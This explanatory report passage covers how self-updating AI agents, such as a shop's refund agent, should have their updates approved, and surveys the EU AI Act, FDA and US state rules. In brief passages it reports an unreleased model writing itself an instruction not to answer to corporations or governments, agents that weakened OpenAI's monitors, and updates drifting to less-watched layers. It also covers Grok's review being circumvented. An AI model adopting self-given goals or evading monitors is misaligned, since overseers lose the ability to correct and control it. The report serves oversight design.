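*The Alignment Flywheel* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026) describes the approval process in more detail. Its design leaves the agent unchanged and updates a separate safety checker. The agent proposes an action, such as a reply to a hospital patient. The checker returns a safety score and a measure of its own uncertainty, and an enforcement program then allows the reply, blocks it, asks for a revision or passes it to a person. If the agent starts giving bad advice about medication, the hospital can correct the checker without waiting for a new model.

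Corrections go out in dated, digitally signed governance batches. Each batch lists the corrections, its starting and resulting versions, the failures that prompted it and the test results. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce for that exact content, so changing the content later makes the signature invalid. Software may install the batch only if the signature is valid, the test evidence is present and the starting version is on the allowed upgrade path. The last condition stops a correction written for version 4 from reaching version 6, where it might have a different effect.

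A release record then tracks the batch through a staged release, showing its current status and the measurements from the first systems to receive it. If something gets worse, the release manager records a rollback and returns the systems to the earlier allowed version. Everything goes into a log where programs can add entries but can't remove them.

The shop could use the same format for its own updates to record who approved each note. But a signature doesn't prove that the manager read what she signed. If the loop puts 60 notes into a weekly batch, she signs for all of them at once, including the one about refunds that she only skimmed.

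Malomgré and Simoens tried the design in two software demonstrations. In the first, a checker wrongly accepted 4,927 cells of a three-dimensional grid. Twelve rounds of corrections removed all these errors and kept the 783 correctly accepted cells. The second was a simulated hospital assistant with 15 fixed cases. At first, the enforcement program allowed six replies and sent nine to a person. After two batches, it allowed nine, blocked six and sent none to a person.

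Malomgré and Simoens take that last result as a sign that the system works, but the two batches also took nine decisions away from clinical staff. If a batch reduces referrals for human review, the people who would have done that review should have to approve the batch.

The demonstrations provide the weakest evidence on approval itself. A sample batch in the appendix has the words "regression-verified" in place of a signature, and its rollout information field is empty. Malomgré and Simoens say that their results don't establish production safety or clinical validity. So neither proposal includes a test on a deployed agent that updates itself.

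### Comparing four kinds of change

How much approval an update needs depends on how well a reviewer can understand it, how much it affects and how completely the organization can undo it.

| Change | Legibility | Reach | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt edit | Easy to read, though its effect is hard to predict | Every conversation that uses the prompt | The old text is easy to restore, but notes saved in the meantime remain |
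| Memory entry | Easy to read singly, hard to review in thousands | One customer or everybody, depending on who can retrieve it | Easy to delete, but skills derived from it may survive |
| New tool permission | Usually one clear line in a settings file | Everything the tool can touch | Quick to withdraw, but completed payments may be final |
| Weight update | Unreadable to people, who must rely on tests | Every use of the model | Complete if someone kept the old weights, but good changes go too |

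Tallam gives three of these illustrative scores, from 0 to 1, for how easily people can observe them and how easily people can reverse them. The agent's description of itself, which is part of its prompt, scores 1.00 and 0.95, memory scores 0.55 and 0.35, and weights score 0.15 and 0.10. The order is plausible, but the scheme omits tool permissions. These may matter most for the shop, because Monday's note could cost money only while the agent was able to pay.

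Model weights may become a little easier to interpret. In November 2026, researchers at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra had used a model's weights alone to identify the video game that model played, Pong. According to the Hindustan Times, however, the models in these experiments were thousands of times smaller than Astra. For now, anyone who approves new weights for a commercial agent is relying on test results.

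### Small edits with large effects

The size of an update is a poor guide to its effect, so it's a poor basis for deciding which updates need a manager's approval. NVIDIA replaced its whole routing model with a much smaller one and reported no loss of accuracy. Tallam changed only two sentences in an agent's description of itself, telling it to be direct and avoid excessive caveats. The average answer to a set of difficult security questions then shrank from 1,580 characters to 508 with GPT-4o mini, but only from 1,726 to 1,530 with Claude Haiku 4.5. A reviewer therefore can't judge even a two-sentence edit without knowing which model the agent runs on.

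Small edits to weights can matter too. The MIT researchers also had Astra repair a small language model with a known bug. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that changing 0.016% of the model's weights raised its score on a maths test from 7.9% to 48.1%, though the bug had left unusual room for improvement.

An agent can write itself instructions that nobody asked for. In one of OpenAI's tests, an unreleased model was summarising its progress on a coding task when it added an instruction that it didn't "answer to corporations or governments". Tom's Hardware's *Unreleased OpenAI Astra model added terrifying rogue additional instructions to its remit* reports that OpenAI saw no difference in the model's behaviour afterwards. A summary that is discarded at the end of a task isn't part of agent state, but if an agent saves its summaries as memories, such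 an instruction could persist without ever appearing in a list of proposed rules.

Small steps can get past an approver just as they get past a gate. Suppose the shop had let its loop raise the refund limit by up to 10% at a time without asking. Ten increases would take a £50 limit to about £130. Tallam calls this compositional drift, in which a series of reasonable updates leads to behaviour that nobody authorised, and measures the total change between two dates as

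$$
D(t_0,t_1) = \sum_{\ell} \alpha_\ell\, d_\ell\!\left(z^{(\ell)}_{t_0},\, z^{(\ell)}_{t_1}\right).
$$

Here $z^{(\ell)}_{t}$ is the state of layer $\ell$ at time $t$, $d_\ell$ is how far that layer has moved, and $\alpha_\ell$ is its importance for safety. The shop could set $t_0$ to the last version that a person approved and require a new approval whenever $D$ passes a limit, however small the latest step was. Choosing a good $d_\ell$ is difficult. Deleting the word "not" can reverse a prompt's meaning but barely changes the prompt by most measures of text, so the shop would need to measure behaviour as well.

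Tallam argues that if people watch one layer closely, optimisation will tend to move to the layers they watch less, without any intention to deceive. If the shop's manager keeps rejecting a sentence in the prompt, the loop may produce the same effect by changing a note. Who reviews an update should therefore depend on its content. "Refund anyone who complains twice" needs the accountant's approval wherever the loop stores it.

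### How bad instructions reached Grok

Approval can fail even when people make the changes. In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, found an instruction in its prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. According to Fortune (2025), xAI's chief engineer blamed a new employee, said the company had reverted the change as soon as people pointed it out, and took this as a sign that the system was working. But the public found the instruction after release, and an approval process should have caught it before then.

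On 14 May, somebody changed the prompt again, and Grok began making claims about "white genocide" in South Africa. This time a review process existed, but xAI said it "was circumvented", as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports. The company promised extra checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review. It also said it would publish Grok's prompts and set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

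Less than two months later, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". According to xAI, an update on the night of 7 July to code upstream of the chatbot restored old instructions. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", eWeek reports, and others told it to match the tone of users' posts. xAI blamed these instructions, not the underlying model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. The instructions were live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot. The company then removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

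In May, a person got around the review, so xAI had to make it technically impossible to change the prompt without approval. In July, the instructions arrived through other code, which a check on edits to the prompt file could easily miss. The shop can guard against both failures by checking the complete instructions just before they reach the model. If their hash doesn't match the currently approved version, the software should refuse to use them. Approval also has to end when the shop retires a version, or old instructions could be reused under an approval that is still valid.

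This account relies on xAI's own explanations, and the company had reason to blame a rogue employee or stray code rather than a wider failure of management. In the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), members of a congressional task force asked which checks xAI had actually introduced after May, and whether it had followed a different process for that update.

### Provider and deployer

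The shop can approve changes to the agent's prompt, notes, tools and workflow code. The provider controls the model's weights, and the shop may not notice when they change. Tallam had a similar problem with text-embedding-3-large, an OpenAI model that turns text into numbers so that software can compare meanings. OpenAI offers no dated version of it, so Tallam plans to archive the numbers it produced in case the model later gives different ones. The shop's memory search may depend on a similar model. If the provider replaced that model, the agent could start retrieving different notes even though the notes were frozen.

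A pinned version prevents such surprises for as long as the provider keeps it available. The contract should specify how much notice the shop gets before the provider withdraws a version, and how long the old and new versions will overlap. If the shop needs a week for its tests and then a 30-day watch period, it needs both versions for at least 37 days. Testing and watching each version this way is hard to combine with very fast updating. At Cursor's maximum pace, 144 versions could appear during a 30-day watch, so a deployer would have to trust the provider's gate or give up most of the updates.

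The shop must also repeat its tests when it moves to a new version of the model. It tested the instruction about scanned returns with one set of weights, and another model may respond differently to the same words. Malomgré and Simoens note that failures often emerge where components of different versions meet.

They think a vendor can't be expected to know each customer's approval rules or its reading of local regulations. So in their design, the vendor sets the level of uncertainty at which its checker should not be trusted, and the deployer separately tracks whether it has audited enough similar cases. Either can send a case to a person. The shop could likewise treat its provider's safety tests as useful evidence that doesn't cover the shop's refund rules.

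The provider and the shop should each be able to freeze the parts they control without asking the other. The provider may see a fault across fifty customers before any of them recognises it, and only the shop can know that a refund was unauthorised. The shop also needs a contractual right to keep its current weights during an investigation, or the provider could replace the version that the engineer is trying to reproduce. An urgent security fix is a fair exception if the provider announces it at once and saves the old version.

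Lifting a freeze should be harder than ordering one. Whoever ordered the freeze should have to agree before updates resume, so that a provider eager to release a new model can't end the shop's investigation.

### When a person should approve

Requiring a person to approve every change looks like the safest rule, and it is realistic for changes to weights. The Rio Times reports that researchers let a model with 27 billion weights edit itself, and that they want a person to approve every model made this way. In eight sessions, the model submitted three edits and withdrew five. The best edit raised its accuracy on maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. A person can review three edits, but a maths score wouldn't help them judge whether the model still refuses dangerous requests.

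There are many more notes and rules. The agents that Tayebati and colleagues tested proposed about 144 rules per run. At three minutes per rule, a person would have needed more than seven hours to review each run's rules.

A delay in reviewing a change often does little harm. If a note has no effect until somebody approves it, the shop just waits longer for an improvement. Delay matters more when the update is a repair. It also matters more when the agent adopts changes before a person reviews them, because other parts of the agent can build on a bad change in the meantime.

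Careless approval is the more serious problem. Suppose the loop drafts 200 notes a week and the manager has five hours to review them. She could spend 90 seconds on each, and perhaps catch half of the harmful ones. Or software could pick out the 50 riskiest, and she could spend six minutes on each of those and catch 90%. If $q$ is the share of harmful notes that the software puts in front of her, selective review is better when

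$$
0.9\,q > 0.5, \qquad q > 0.56.
$$

These rates are invented, but selective review depends on how well the software chooses which notes to send. If it sends her 80% of the harmful notes, she catches 72% of all harmful notes. If it sends her 40%, she catches 36% and would have done better to skim everything.

Malomgré and Simoens propose three levels of oversight. In low-risk uses, software verifies and prepares corrections while people look at anomalies and periodic reports. In medium-risk uses, people read summaries and authorise each batch. In high-risk uses, they also examine individual cases and sign every batch. The shop's single agent carries all three levels of risk, so it makes more sense to set the level of oversight by type of update.

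| Update | Who approves it | Extra condition |
|---|---|---|
| Note that only one customer's conversations can retrieve | The automatic gate | A person reads a weekly sample |
| Shared note or skill | The gate, or the service manager if it concerns money, legal rights or personal data | Staged release |
| System prompt | The service manager and an engineer | They read the complete instructions that the model will receive |
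| Tool permission or spending limit | The accountant | The loop may suggest it but never apply it |
| New weights | The provider releases them and the shop's engineer accepts them | The old version stays available |
| Evaluator, gate, logs or the loop itself | The owner and someone who doesn't run the loop | No automatic route |

The shop can test whether the manager catches harmful updates by adding known bad ones to her queue, on a copy where they can't take effect. If she approves six out of 20, she is missing about 30% of harmful updates of that kind. She may need more time to review each update, or the gate may need to send her fewer.

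## What the law requires of continuous updates

None of the main laws on updating AI would require the shop to ask an outsider before its loop changes a note. The EU's AI Act reserves its strictest duties for uses such as hiring, California and New York regulate the developers of the largest models, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. Sofa refunds fall outside all of them, though ordinary consumer and data-protection law still applies. The AI rules matter more to a company whose agent ranks job applicants or emergency calls, and to the provider that trains the shop's model. The AI Act also covers companies outside the EU if people use their systems' output there, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act with this year's amendments marked.

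### When an update makes a new system

Before releasing a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on data quality, human oversight and accuracy. If somebody later makes a "substantial modification", the law treats the result as a new system that needs its own assessment. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), published by the Brussels think tank CERRE, examines how Article 3(23) defines that term. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the CERRE members that supported or contributed to the paper's series.

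The definition has three parts, which fit together like this:

$$
S = \neg P \land (C \lor I).
$$

A change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose that the provider had assessed. A planned change is therefore never substantial, even if it affects accuracy, but the system must still meet the requirements afterwards.

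Under paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 43*, a change to a system that keeps learning after release isn't substantial if the provider determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128*, an explanatory passage from the Act's preamble, describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". That is broad enough to include a loop that rewrites prompts or saves notes, although the Act doesn't mention either.

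CERRE reads Article 43(4) as covering changes that the provider has anticipated and assessed, as long as they stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. The provider doesn't need to know the exact wording of a future prompt edit, since that requirement would make the article useless for systems that learn. But a general statement such as "the software may improve its prompts" is not enough, because it would cover almost any change. For a hiring agent, the provider could document which part of the prompt the loop may edit, which tests each edit must pass and how far selection rates may move.

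Many ordinary updates are hard to classify. CERRE imagines a retailer that uses an AI system to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. Extending the system to internal promotions, with new data and video analysis, would probably be a substantial modification. It's less clear whether it would be one if the retailer retrained the model on the last twelve months of applications, changed the scoring weights through the vendor's own settings page, or started using the system for all its vacancies, or if the vendor replaced the underlying language model with a newer version. In June 2026, the EU's AI Office, which supervises parts of the Act, was still writing guidelines on the subject.

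CERRE also describes a hospital where four AI systems pass results to one another. The first estimates the risk of surgery, and a routine update makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The provider had planned the update, so it probably doesn't count as substantial. But another system raises alarms based on those risk scores, and nobody has tested it with the new ones. It may perform worse even though nobody has changed it. The definition applies to one system at a time, so it fits poorly when an agent is made of several.

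For high-risk uses such as hiring and education, the provider carries out the new assessment itself, with no outside body involved. Outside assessors are more common for biometric systems and for products such as medical devices. According to the *Blue Guide*, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules, a provider needn't repeat tests on aspects that the modification doesn't affect. The main burden for the provider of a hiring agent is therefore testing and paperwork rather than waiting for outside approval.

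### Duties that have not started yet

Most of the duties for high-risk AI are not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses the AI Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring. For AI in products that already have EU safety rules, they apply from 2 August 2028.

The postponement covers only the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. The rules on new assessments (Article 43) and incident reports (Article 73) fall outside those sections, so they have formally applied since 2 August 2026. But both articles cover only high-risk systems, and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk are among those postponed. The two articles therefore probably have little practical effect until the postponed rules apply. This isn't explicit in the regulation,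 so a cautious provider might prepare to report earlier.

Systems already on the market get further relief. If a provider releases a hiring agent before December 2027, the high-risk rules won't apply to it unless its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Recital 177 of the Act treats a significant design change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. That test is hard to apply to an older agent that rewrites itself every night. The agent may never have had a first assessment, so there may be no documented plan to compare its edits with. Each night's edit may also be too small to count as substantial, even if a year of edits together is substantial.

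The exemption also gives providers a reason to stop improving older agents. An agent keeps its exemption if it stays as it was in November 2027, but may lose it if the provider redesigns the agent to be safer.

### Feedback loops

Article 15(4) comes closest to regulating the fault in the shop's loop. It requires the developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. Suppose a hiring agent shortlists mostly men, recruiters interview the people on the shortlist, and the agent then learns that successful candidates tend to be men. The developer would have to design the agent to prevent or reduce this effect and take steps to correct it.

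To find such a bias, the provider may need data on applicants' ethnicity or health, which EU law normally protects from this kind of use. The Omnibus allows the use of such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and it specifically mentions systems whose outputs influence later inputs. The provider must meet certain conditions, including deleting the data once it has corrected the bias.

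Article 15(4) doesn't require anyone to freeze a faulty loop, and it doesn't set a limit on bias. Its wording also fits discrimination better than the shop's problem. An agent that gives everybody wrongful refunds has learned from its own mistaken outputs, but it's debatable whether those outputs are "biased".

### Changing a system after a serious incident

The Act defines a serious incident as one that results in a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, a provider must report as soon as it establishes a likely link between its system and the incident, and no later than 15 days after learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure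 or a widespread infringement. A provider that doesn't have all the facts can send an incomplete report first.

Article 73(6) then requires the provider to investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action without delay. It also protects the evidence by requiring the provider to inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that involves "altering the AI system concerned in a way which may affect" a later evaluation of the causes. The provider doesn't need their permission, so it can start changing the system as soon as it has informed them.

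Read literally, the limit applies only to investigations, so it doesn't cover an emergency repair or a nightly loop that rewrites the agent's memory before anyone has examined it, though either could destroy the evidence. The European Commission (2025) published draft guidance in September. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* summarises it more broadly, as a ban on making such alterations during the investigation without telling the authorities. On that reading, a provider that leaves its loop running could be in breach. A provider can avoid this dispute by copying the agent and freezing the loop before reporting the incident.

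The law also helps to preserve logs. Once the high-risk duties begin, Article 19 will require providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, compared with Anthropic's default of 30 days. The Omnibus also lets the AI Office order a company to retain any data and documents the Office needs to check compliance. That power covers most agents whose maker also developed the underlying model, such as an OpenAI agent running on an OpenAI model, but it wouldn't normally cover an agent built on another company's model.

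### General-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which power chatbots and most agents. These rules have applied since August 2025, and the Omnibus didn't delay them, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* points out. They include stricter duties for the most capable models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk.

In July 2025, the European Commission (2025) issued guidelines on who has these duties. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a model that its original provider keeps training remains the same model in law, however much it changes. Another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new one only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission expects this to happen only in exceptional circumstances,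 and even then the company's duties cover only its modification.

A nightly fine-tune is nowhere near that threshold. A common estimate of training compute is $6ND$, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens. For a model of 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, this gives

$$
6 \times (8\times10^{9}) \times (1.5\times10^{13}) = 7.2\times10^{23}
$$

operations, so the threshold is $2.4\times10^{23}$. Fine-tuning the same model on 100 million tokens takes about $4.8\times10^{18}$. Even if a company had to add up all its runs, it would need 50,000 of them, or one every night for 137 years.

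If the company doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of $10^{23}$ operations, or a third of $10^{25}$ for a model with systemic risk, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*. Even the lower threshold would take 19 years of nightly runs to reach. Compute is easy to measure but is a poor indicator of safety. In experiments by Shao and colleagues, an agent's refusal rate for malware requests fell by 45 points without any training.

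The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) has a better test for the original provider. A company that signs its safety chapter writes a report for each model with systemic risk, explaining why the risks are acceptable. It must update the report when it has reason to think this explanation no longer holds, for instance because further training or new tools have made the model more capable. If the reason is a change the company deliberately made to the model, it must finish updating the report before releasing that change. For its most capable models, it normally has to update the report at least every six months.

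This test can catch a gradual decline because it depends on whether the argument for the model's safety still holds, not on the size of the latest change. But it relies on the company noticing that the argument has failed. The Code is also voluntary, and the Omnibus describes such codes as having limited legal effect, although companies can use an approved code to show that they comply.

Some duties apply whether or not a company signs the Code. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes Article 55, which requires providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay". The Act doesn't specify a number of days, but the Code sets deadlines ranging from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 for serious harm to health or property.

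### The FDA's plan for later changes

Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA authorise a predetermined change control plan together with a medical device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without seeking approval again. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2024) explains what the plan should contain. The guidance isn't binding, but manufacturers have good reason to follow it.

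The plan starts by describing the planned modifications. For example, the manufacturer of a program that looks for bleeding in brain scans might plan to retrain it every three months on images from new scanners. The FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test and that should keep the device within its intended use. The manufacturer also says whether software or people will make each change, and whether the change will apply to every hospital or vary between them.

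The modification protocol describes how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test its performance and release each update. In the example, three radiologists might label the test scans, and the manufacturer would keep those scans out of training. A new version might have to find at least 92% of bleeds and correctly clear at least 88% of healthy scans. If it misses either target, hospitals keep the old version.

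The last part, the impact assessment, weighs the benefits and risks. It compares the device with each modification against the device without any, and considers how the modifications affect one another and their combined effect. This addresses two weaknesses of automatic gates, which tend to compare each update only with the previous one and to test updates separately. The assessment is still a prediction, since the manufacturer writes it before any of the new versions exist.

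The FDA can require a manufacturer to notify it if the device doesn't work as intended under the plan. The ordinary rules apply to a change outside the plan, so the manufacturer needs a new submission if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

Article 43(4) of the AI Act would allow a plan very similar to the one a device manufacturer gives the FDA. The FDA examines the manufacturer's plan before the device goes on sale, whereas the maker of a hiring agent in the EU assesses its own.

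### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers companies that train models with more than $10^{26}$ operations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one, a phrase SB 53 doesn't define. The law doesn't require approval, so a developer can release the model the same day it publishes the report.

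A large developer must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. A company may therefore have to explain a change to its rules for updating models without having to disclose anything about most of the updates.

SB 53 requires reports of critical safety incidents, a narrow category that would not normally cover unauthorised refunds. It includes deaths or injuries caused by loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The agents that weakened OpenAI's monitors in 2026 might meet the deception condition, but whether they showed a materially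 higher catastrophic risk is a matter of judgement.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final version closely follows California's law, including its trigger for transparency reports, but gives developers less time to report an incident.

| Rule | Deadline for reporting | Start |
|---|---|---|
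| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | August 2026 on paper, in practice December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU Code of Practice, systemic-risk models | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Voluntary, for companies that have signed |
| FDA, deaths and serious injuries | 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent action is needed to protect the public | In force |
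| California, critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, critical safety incidents | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

Neither state's deadline requires a developer to stop updating the model. SB 53 also has no equivalent of Article 73(6), so it doesn't prevent a developer from replacing the faulty version before anyone outside the company has examined it.

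### An automatic prompt edit

Suppose a vendor's hiring agent is in use in 2028 and the high-risk rules apply to it. One night the update loop adds the instruction "Prefer candidates with no gaps in their employment" because recruiters had given such candidates good ratings. The instruction hurts people who took parental leave or were ill.

The agent's purpose hasn't changed, but the edit may well affect compliance, because it can make the rankings discriminatory. The vendor's documentation therefore determines whether the edit is a substantial modification. A general statement that the loop can revise prompts would be a weak defence. The defence would be stronger if the vendor had set limits on differences between groups and tested every edit against them, and this edit had passed. If the edit had failed and the loop had released it anyway, the change would be outside the plan.

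Who is responsible depends on who runs the update loop. If the retailer added its own loop to the vendor's agent, a substantial modification, which could be a single sentence written overnight by software, would make the retailer the provider, with all of a provider's duties. Under the Omnibus, the vendor would then have to give the retailer technical documentation, known failure modes and access for testing.

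Under California law, editing a frontier model's prompt probably doesn't create a substantially modified version, because the model's weights stay the same. That reading favors developers, but prompt edits can still cause harm. xAI attributed Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025 to its instructions rather than the underlying model.

### A scheduled fine-tune

A scheduled fine-tune is the easiest of the three changes to approve in advance because the provider knows when it will happen, roughly what data it will use and how to test the result. An FDA plan can cover it, as in the brain-scan example.

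In the EU, the provider of a hiring agent can include annual retraining in its first assessment. CERRE warns that retraining on new data, even data of the same kind, can shift the agent's relative performance across demographic groups. The provider should therefore specify both the retraining procedure and the largest shift it will accept. If retraining produces a larger shift, the provider can discard the new weights and keep the old version in service.

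The plan would not necessarily cover a new base model from the provider's supplier. The Act requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the agent's provider needs to comply. That agreement is a good place to pin the model version and set a notice period for changes. Without these terms, the supplier could change the model before the agent's provider had assessed the change.

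A staged release may itself fall under the Act, which exempts research and testing before release but not testing in real-world conditions. CERRE notes that companies often send selected users to a new version in an A/B test, and it isn't clear when this amounts to placing the version on the market. The Act allows real-world testing of high-risk systems under specific conditions. If a fine-tune is a substantial modification, giving it to 5% of users to find out whether it is safe may already have to meet those conditions.

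### An emergency fix after a death

For the last change, imagine an agent that ranks emergency calls, again after December 2027. An overnight update gives lower priority to callers who sound calm. On Wednesday a man describes his chest pain calmly, waits too long for an ambulance and dies. On Thursday the emergency service suspects that the agent caused the delay.

The service can move all calls to human staff immediately, because this doesn't alter the agent. The provider should copy the agent, stop the update loop and report the incident. If someone has died, the report is due as soon as the provider or the service suspects a causal link, and within 10 days at the latest. The provider can repair the agent or test changes to it after telling the authority.

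The repair may itself be a substantial modification. The provider didn't foresee the fault, so it didn't plan the repair, and a new way of ranking callers affects accuracy. Article 43(4) has no exception for emergencies. The *Blue Guide* treats software repairs as maintenance if they don't affect compliance, but this repair is meant to restore compliance, so it's unclear whether it counts as maintenance.

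A rollback avoids most of the difficulty, because a provider that returns to a version it has already assessed hasn't created a new system in any ordinary sense. Similarly, the FDA's guidance on software changes to medical devices generally doesn't call for a new submission when a manufacturer restores a device to its last cleared specification, though the manufacturer usually has 10 working days to report a correction made to reduce a risk to health. A company with an update loop therefore has a legal reason, besides the technical ones, to keep every assessed version ready for use.

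If the call-ranking agent had been a medical device, the provider would have reported the death under the EU's medical device rules instead, because Article 73 of the AI Act limits reports about those devices to breaches of fundamental rights. Providers should find out which authority to notify before an incident occurs.

### Approving the process or each update

A regulator could hardly review every update to a product that changes this often. A product updated every five hours could have 1,752 versions a year. If each version took an official two working days to review, the regulator would need about 16 full-time reviewers for that product alone. The reviews would also delay repairs.

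Approving the process also forces the provider to choose its tests and limits before it sees any results. A company that has already spent a month training a new version will be tempted to look for a test that the new version passes. An approved protocol makes this harder, provided somebody checks that the company followed it.

The strongest argument against approving updates in advance is that the plan covers only what its writers thought of. The call-ranking provider might have set limits for age, sex and language but not for tone of voice. Its loop could then follow the plan exactly and still make the agent dangerous. A person who read the edit "give lower priority to calm callers" might well object, even if the plan allowed it. Individual review adds much less when an update changes the model's weights, because there is no such sentence to read.

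Providers also have a reason to make their plans broad. CERRE points out that the scope of the first assessment determines who must reassess the system later, and how often. A plan that permits nearly any change therefore saves the most work. An FDA reviewer can reject such a plan, but a company that does its own assessment has to limit the plan voluntarily.

On balance, advance approval suits changes of a known kind with measurable effects, such as retraining on fresh data. The plan should require comparing each version with the one originally assessed, not just with the one before it. New tools, new purposes and changes to the tests should get individual review because they can make the original assessment irrelevant. These changes are also rarer, so reviewers can keep up with them.

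A plan should also specify when the approval ends. Article 43(4) doesn't cover whether a provider can keep relying on its plan after an update that followed the plan has caused a serious incident. A provider could address this in the plan by requiring that automatic updates stop after any such incident until someone has reassessed the process.
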